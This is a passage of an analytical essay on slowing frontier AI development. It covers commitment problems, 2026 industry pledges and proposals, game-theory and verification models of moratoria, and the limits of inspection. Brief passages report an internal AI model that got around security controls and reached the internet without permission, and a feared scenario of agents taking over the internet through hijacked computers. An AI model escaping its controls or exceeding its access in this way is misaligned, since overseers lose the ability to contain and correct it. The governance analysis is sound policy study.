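Two people who agree about the present danger can therefore disagree by a century about how long to wait. The moral question of whether to count future people makes the most difference when progress is slow. When progress is fast, people on both sides of that question want a delay of at least a few years.

Nobody has measured r. Bostrom's tables range from no progress to a 99% cut in risk each year, and he offers his four stages only as an illustration. To measure the rate, researchers would need to know the risk at two times, but informed people today put the chance of extinction anywhere from almost zero to near certainty. A method that makes today's models behave better may also do little to improve a superintelligence's behavior.

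The rate also depends on what people do with the time. A year in which developers move staff and computing power to safety research should reduce the risk more than a year in which their data centres stand idle. This favours short pauses that governments or companies renew only if the last one produced clear progress. That condition would also guard against delaying like Bostrom's swimmer, who postpones the plunge without learning more about the water.

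## Can rival companies and countries slow down together?

A delay of a year or two might never happen, even if it would be worthwhile. A company that delays its next model to do safety work may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that doesn't. A government that restrains its companies may lose its lead to another country. Everyone might be safer if they all slowed down, but each would do even better by carrying on while the others waited. This is a *commitment problem*, in which all sides would benefit from a promise that none can trust the others to keep.

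### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and its website soon listed 1,171.

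The statement's signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, which someone who opposes a slowdown today could also support. Some news reports, including ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), treated the statement as a demand to slow down. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

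In September, Amodei went further and called for an actual slowdown. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, AI agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face, but with similar faults, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
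2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

The first step comes closest to solving the commitment problem, because a promise to slow down is worth little if outsiders can't see whether the company has kept it. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for its rivals.

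On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three.

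The Accord creates no legal duties, and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start". The same day, OpenAI presented a range of products designed to make AI more independent.

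Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a possible law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new law.

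Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay on the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

### What is in place and what is only promised

The companies' own actions have been much smaller than their proposals.

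| Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has begun working with them |
| Outside audits and board oversight | Six companies have promised them, without penalties for failing |
| Delay before training a new model | OpenAI delayed training in September; Anthropic has moved its next run from November to January at the earliest |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment |
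| 60 to 90-day wait for all companies | Proposed |
| Common limits on the pace of AI | Proposed |
| US–China hotline for AI incidents | The White House has taken steps to set it up |
| US–China limits on the pace of AI | None |

OpenAI delayed training after one of its internal models got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic says it delayed training as a precaution, and that it will wait longer if its safety work is not good enough by January.

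Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) sees this as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with their rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

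The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests how much further Amodei would go if everyone had to do the same, which makes it a rough measure of the commitment problem.

The hotline could help each government learn of an accident before mistaking its effects for an attack, but it would not slow AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963 and took another nine years to agree on the first limits on long-range missiles.

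Amodei also hopes that competition will spread good practices. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety policy, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the policy after a few candidates do this. This probably works for policies that hurt a company much less than losing good engineers would. A long delay to a new model hurts far more, and Amodei admits that a company that stays in the lead to set an example also speeds up the whole field.

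### Who opposes a joint slowdown?

#### People who fear losing to China

The Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI described a race for "global dominance", and officials thought a hands-off policy would help American companies win it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the administration has since become more careful. But Trump promised on the day of the Accord not to "stifle" AI, and he has resisted new safety rules. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, similarly objected to a moratorium, saying that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

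Amodei shares part of this concern, which is one of his reasons for calling a halt undesirable. He thinks restricting China's access to advanced chips would give American companies enough of a lead to slow down. Anthropic argues that democracies have a large lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it.

#### Critics in China

Critics in China have called American talk of pacing AI a "Cold War tactic". Amodei's plan gives them some grounds, because it asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's supply of chips. A joint slowdown would also preserve America's lead, so Chinese leaders may see it as a request to accept second place, even if the Americans proposing it are sincerely worried about safety.

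The Toda Peace Institute, which studies ways to prevent conflict, thinks agreement among democracies is not enough for risks on the scale Amodei describes. It wants the United Nations to start work on verification now. It would also give the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body whose authority does not depend on one group of countries. Such a body might seem fairer to China, but both governments would have to let it see some of their most valuable secrets.

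#### Antitrust claims

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and an agreement to delay better models could look like a violation. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

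The legal problem mainly affects the second of Amodei's three steps. A company that slows down alone has made no agreement with anyone, and if Congress required every company to wait 60 days, they would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves. In his September essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

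#### Critics who find pacing too weak or self-serving

Häggström calculates that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period might gain only 84 days in total if six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from AI that nobody can stop (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, which is about the length of delay that Todd and Bostrom think could matter most. Both figures are probably too high, because Häggström assumes that all progress stops during each wait, but researchers could carry on with the previous model.

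Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do, and says a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome. That follows if Anthropic's stopping would delay the catastrophe. If a less careful company would reach the same point a few months later, the gain is much smaller and depends on whether Anthropic's example persuades anyone else to stop.

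Mowshowitz supports Amodei's positions on state laws and liability but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in a race to match them. Karpf objects to letting Amodei set the terms and points out that Anthropic was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market while Amodei was calling for restraint. A leading company can also gain from rules that keep companies in their current order. These are reasons for someone other than Anthropic to set the limits, but they don't show that the limits are a bad idea.

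### When does breaking a moratorium stop paying?

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, can show when a promise to hold back is likely to last. Suppose (with invented numbers) that two countries have agreed to a moratorium on superintelligence. Keeping it is worth 30 to each of them. A country that breaks it alone wins a prize worth 100 if all goes well, and loses 500 if its AI causes a catastrophe. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of breaking the moratorium is:

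(1 − p) × 100 − p × 500 = 100 − 600p

This equals 30 when p is 70 ÷ 600, or about 12%. Below that risk, a selfish government would do better to break the moratorium, and above it, to keep it. The threshold would rise to 24% if the prize were 200, or fall to about 3% if the loss were 2,000.

A government's willingness to keep to a moratorium depends on how large it believes the risk is. If the true risk is 20% but one government thinks it is 5%, that government will want to break the agreement. Evidence of danger that both sides accept could therefore do as much as inspections to preserve a moratorium.

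The decision also depends on what each country expects the other to do. Suppose a country gets nothing if its rival wins the prize, and each has an even chance of winning if both race. If there is a catastrophe, both countries lose 500, whichever one causes it.

| Risk of catastrophe | Both keep the moratorium | You break it alone | Your rival breaks it alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 70 | −25 | 22.5 |
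| 15% | 30 | 10 | −75 | −32.5 |

At a 5% risk, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If the other slows down, racing yields 70 instead of 30, and if the other races, it yields 22.5 instead of −25. So both race and get 22.5 each, although both would prefer the 30 they would get by slowing down together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections can change the result. If cheating that is detected in time leads to an open race, a country does better to comply when its chance of being caught in time is above 84%.

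At a 15% risk, a country wants to keep the moratorium if it trusts its rival to do the same, because 30 is more than 10, but it still prefers to race if it expects its rival to cheat, because losing 32.5 is better than losing 75. Keeping the moratorium together and racing each other are both stable outcomes, so the countries might race only because each fears that the other will.

### When is a joint pause in each country's interest?

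*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar choice in more detail. Two countries each decide whether to race to superintelligence or to pause for safety before continuing. A country that races is more likely to get there first, but its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses can still get there first, and if it does, its system is safe.

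The result depends on four things: how far ahead one country is, how much better it is to win than to come second, how uncertain the technology is, and how much a catastrophe would cost. Roussel and colleagues measure that cost in "safe wins", so a cost of 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe victory is good. For two equally capable countries, their formulas give these thresholds:

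| | Lowest cost at which a country pauses if its rival does | Lowest cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, technology fairly predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Coming second is worth 30% of winning | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, technology less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Both countries race below the first threshold, and above the second each pauses whatever the other does. Between the thresholds, a joint pause can last but depends on trust. In the invented example above, where the loss is five times as large as the prize, the first two rows fall in this middle range.

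Sharing the benefits of superintelligence would make a pause easier to keep, because a country would lose less by coming second. Uncertainty about whether extra speed would decide the race also helps, because it makes countries less tempted to cut corners.

When one country is clearly ahead, it would pause more readily than its rival. Suppose that the leader would win nine times out of ten if both countries made the same choice, and that the other conditions are as in the first row. The leader would then pause, whatever its rival did, once the harm of a catastrophe was about equal to the benefit of a safe win. The follower would join only once the harm was about 3.7 times that benefit, because the leader's pause is the follower's best chance to overtake. If Chinese companies are about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate, persuading China to accept a pause may be harder than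 persuading the United States.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a joint pause more likely. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the international AI summits that began in 2023 and President Biden's order on AI safety that year. But in January 2025 President Trump told officials to end Biden's AI rules, so the trend has not been steady. Roussel and colleagues also say that competition still dominates.

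Their model may also make a pause look more attractive than it is. It assumes that pausing removes all the risk, but a real pause would only lower it. It covers two countries that each choose once, and the researchers expect that adding more countries would leave less room for an agreement. The model shows that a pause need not be against a country's interest, but does little to explain how either country would know that the other was keeping to the pause.

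### Why agreements have a clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long two countries could keep checking on each other. It assumes that one is six months behind the other, a gap taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes.

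During a joint pause neither country improves its AI, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that begins later in the pause therefore moves faster, giving the other side less time to notice and respond.

| Month of the pause when a secret advance begins | Months until the follower catches up | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
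|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

In Gan's example, before the cost of monitoring, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If the other side detects the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. Cheating stops paying when the chance q of timely detection satisfies:

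3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q = 2.5

This gives a q of 32%, meaning inspectors need a 32% chance of catching a violation. Keeping the chance that high takes more and more monitoring as the time available shrinks. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating, so both would rather race.

The date changes a great deal with the terms of the agreement and the countries involved.

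| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Restarting after an alarm takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never holds |

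Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by ending it. The last row suggests that equal power between two countries can make cooperation harder. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, which leaves too little time to respond at the monitoring cost Gan assumes. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between them could at least begin.

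These dates are illustrative, because the results are sensitive to the values given to survival and control, and Gan says no evidence guides those values. With the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a renewed race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let its rival cheat than restart it, so its threat to respond isn't credible. Even in the main example, 68% of secret advances would succeed if a country tried them at the point where cheating just stops being worthwhile. Two countries that distrust each other could also still end up racing.

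The general result is more reliable than the dates. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, inspections that are good enough at the start will eventually be too slow. Gan applies this to the AI Futures Project's own proposal, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. That pause is far longer than any period in the table, so it would need cheaper monitoring, a faster response or a limit on new chips.

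Gan also finds that a country that slows down alone can raise the total risk of catastrophe. One rule in the model makes a country's researchers use months-old AI, similar to Anthropic's waiting period. It cuts the risk of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%, but raises the total risk from 80% to 87% if the follower keeps racing. The rule slows the leader most in the last and most dangerous months, when the follower can catch up. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. Other limits reduce the total risk. For example, it falls to 41% if the leader uses 5% of its computing power to make AI more capable and 25% for safety.

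Gan's model is a reason to design a speed limit with the rival's response in mind, and to protect the leader's research from theft. In the model, halving the rate at which ideas reach the follower delays its catching up by 2.9 months, compared with only 1.3 months for halving the growth of its research capacity. This does not mean that a 14-day wait makes the world less safe, because the rule in the model is stricter and applies to a whole country, whereas Anthropic's rivals include other American companies.

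### What can inspectors check?

American officials who assessed the START treaty on nuclear arms separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and responding in time. All three apply to AI, and collecting information is the most developed.

Large data centres are hard to hide, and if a country declares them, inspectors can count the chips and examine the training logs. Evaluators embedded in a cooperating company can see much more. For example, they could check Anthropic's 14-day wait by looking at which models its researchers used and for what.

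Outsiders still cannot reliably tell what an uncooperative data centre is doing, be sure they have found every chip, or detect secret work on algorithms. Monitoring devices on the chips might eventually help, but governments would first have to trust devices that a rival might have designed or tampered with. The employees who signed the July statement wrote that the world still lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development across the frontier.

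The seriousness of a violation is also harder to judge for AI than for missiles. An inspector who finds ten undeclared missiles knows roughly what they can do, but if the inspector finds an undeclared training run, even its developers may not know how capable the model will be. The two governments would need to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach, or every ambiguous finding could restart the race.

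Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. An inspector who examines a training run may learn how to copy it, and a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Gan's model includes only the money spent on monitoring, not these security risks, so it may understate the drawbacks of an agreement.

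The technical limits favour agreements about things that inspectors can count. A cap on new chips during a pause is easier to check than a ban on new ideas, because a government could verify much of it from outside its rival's laboratories by watching factories, shipments and power stations. In Gan's model, the time left to respond would also shrink more slowly under a cap, because a secret project would gain less speed with each month that passed. But the cap would be expensive for chipmakers, and better algorithms would still shorten the time to respond.
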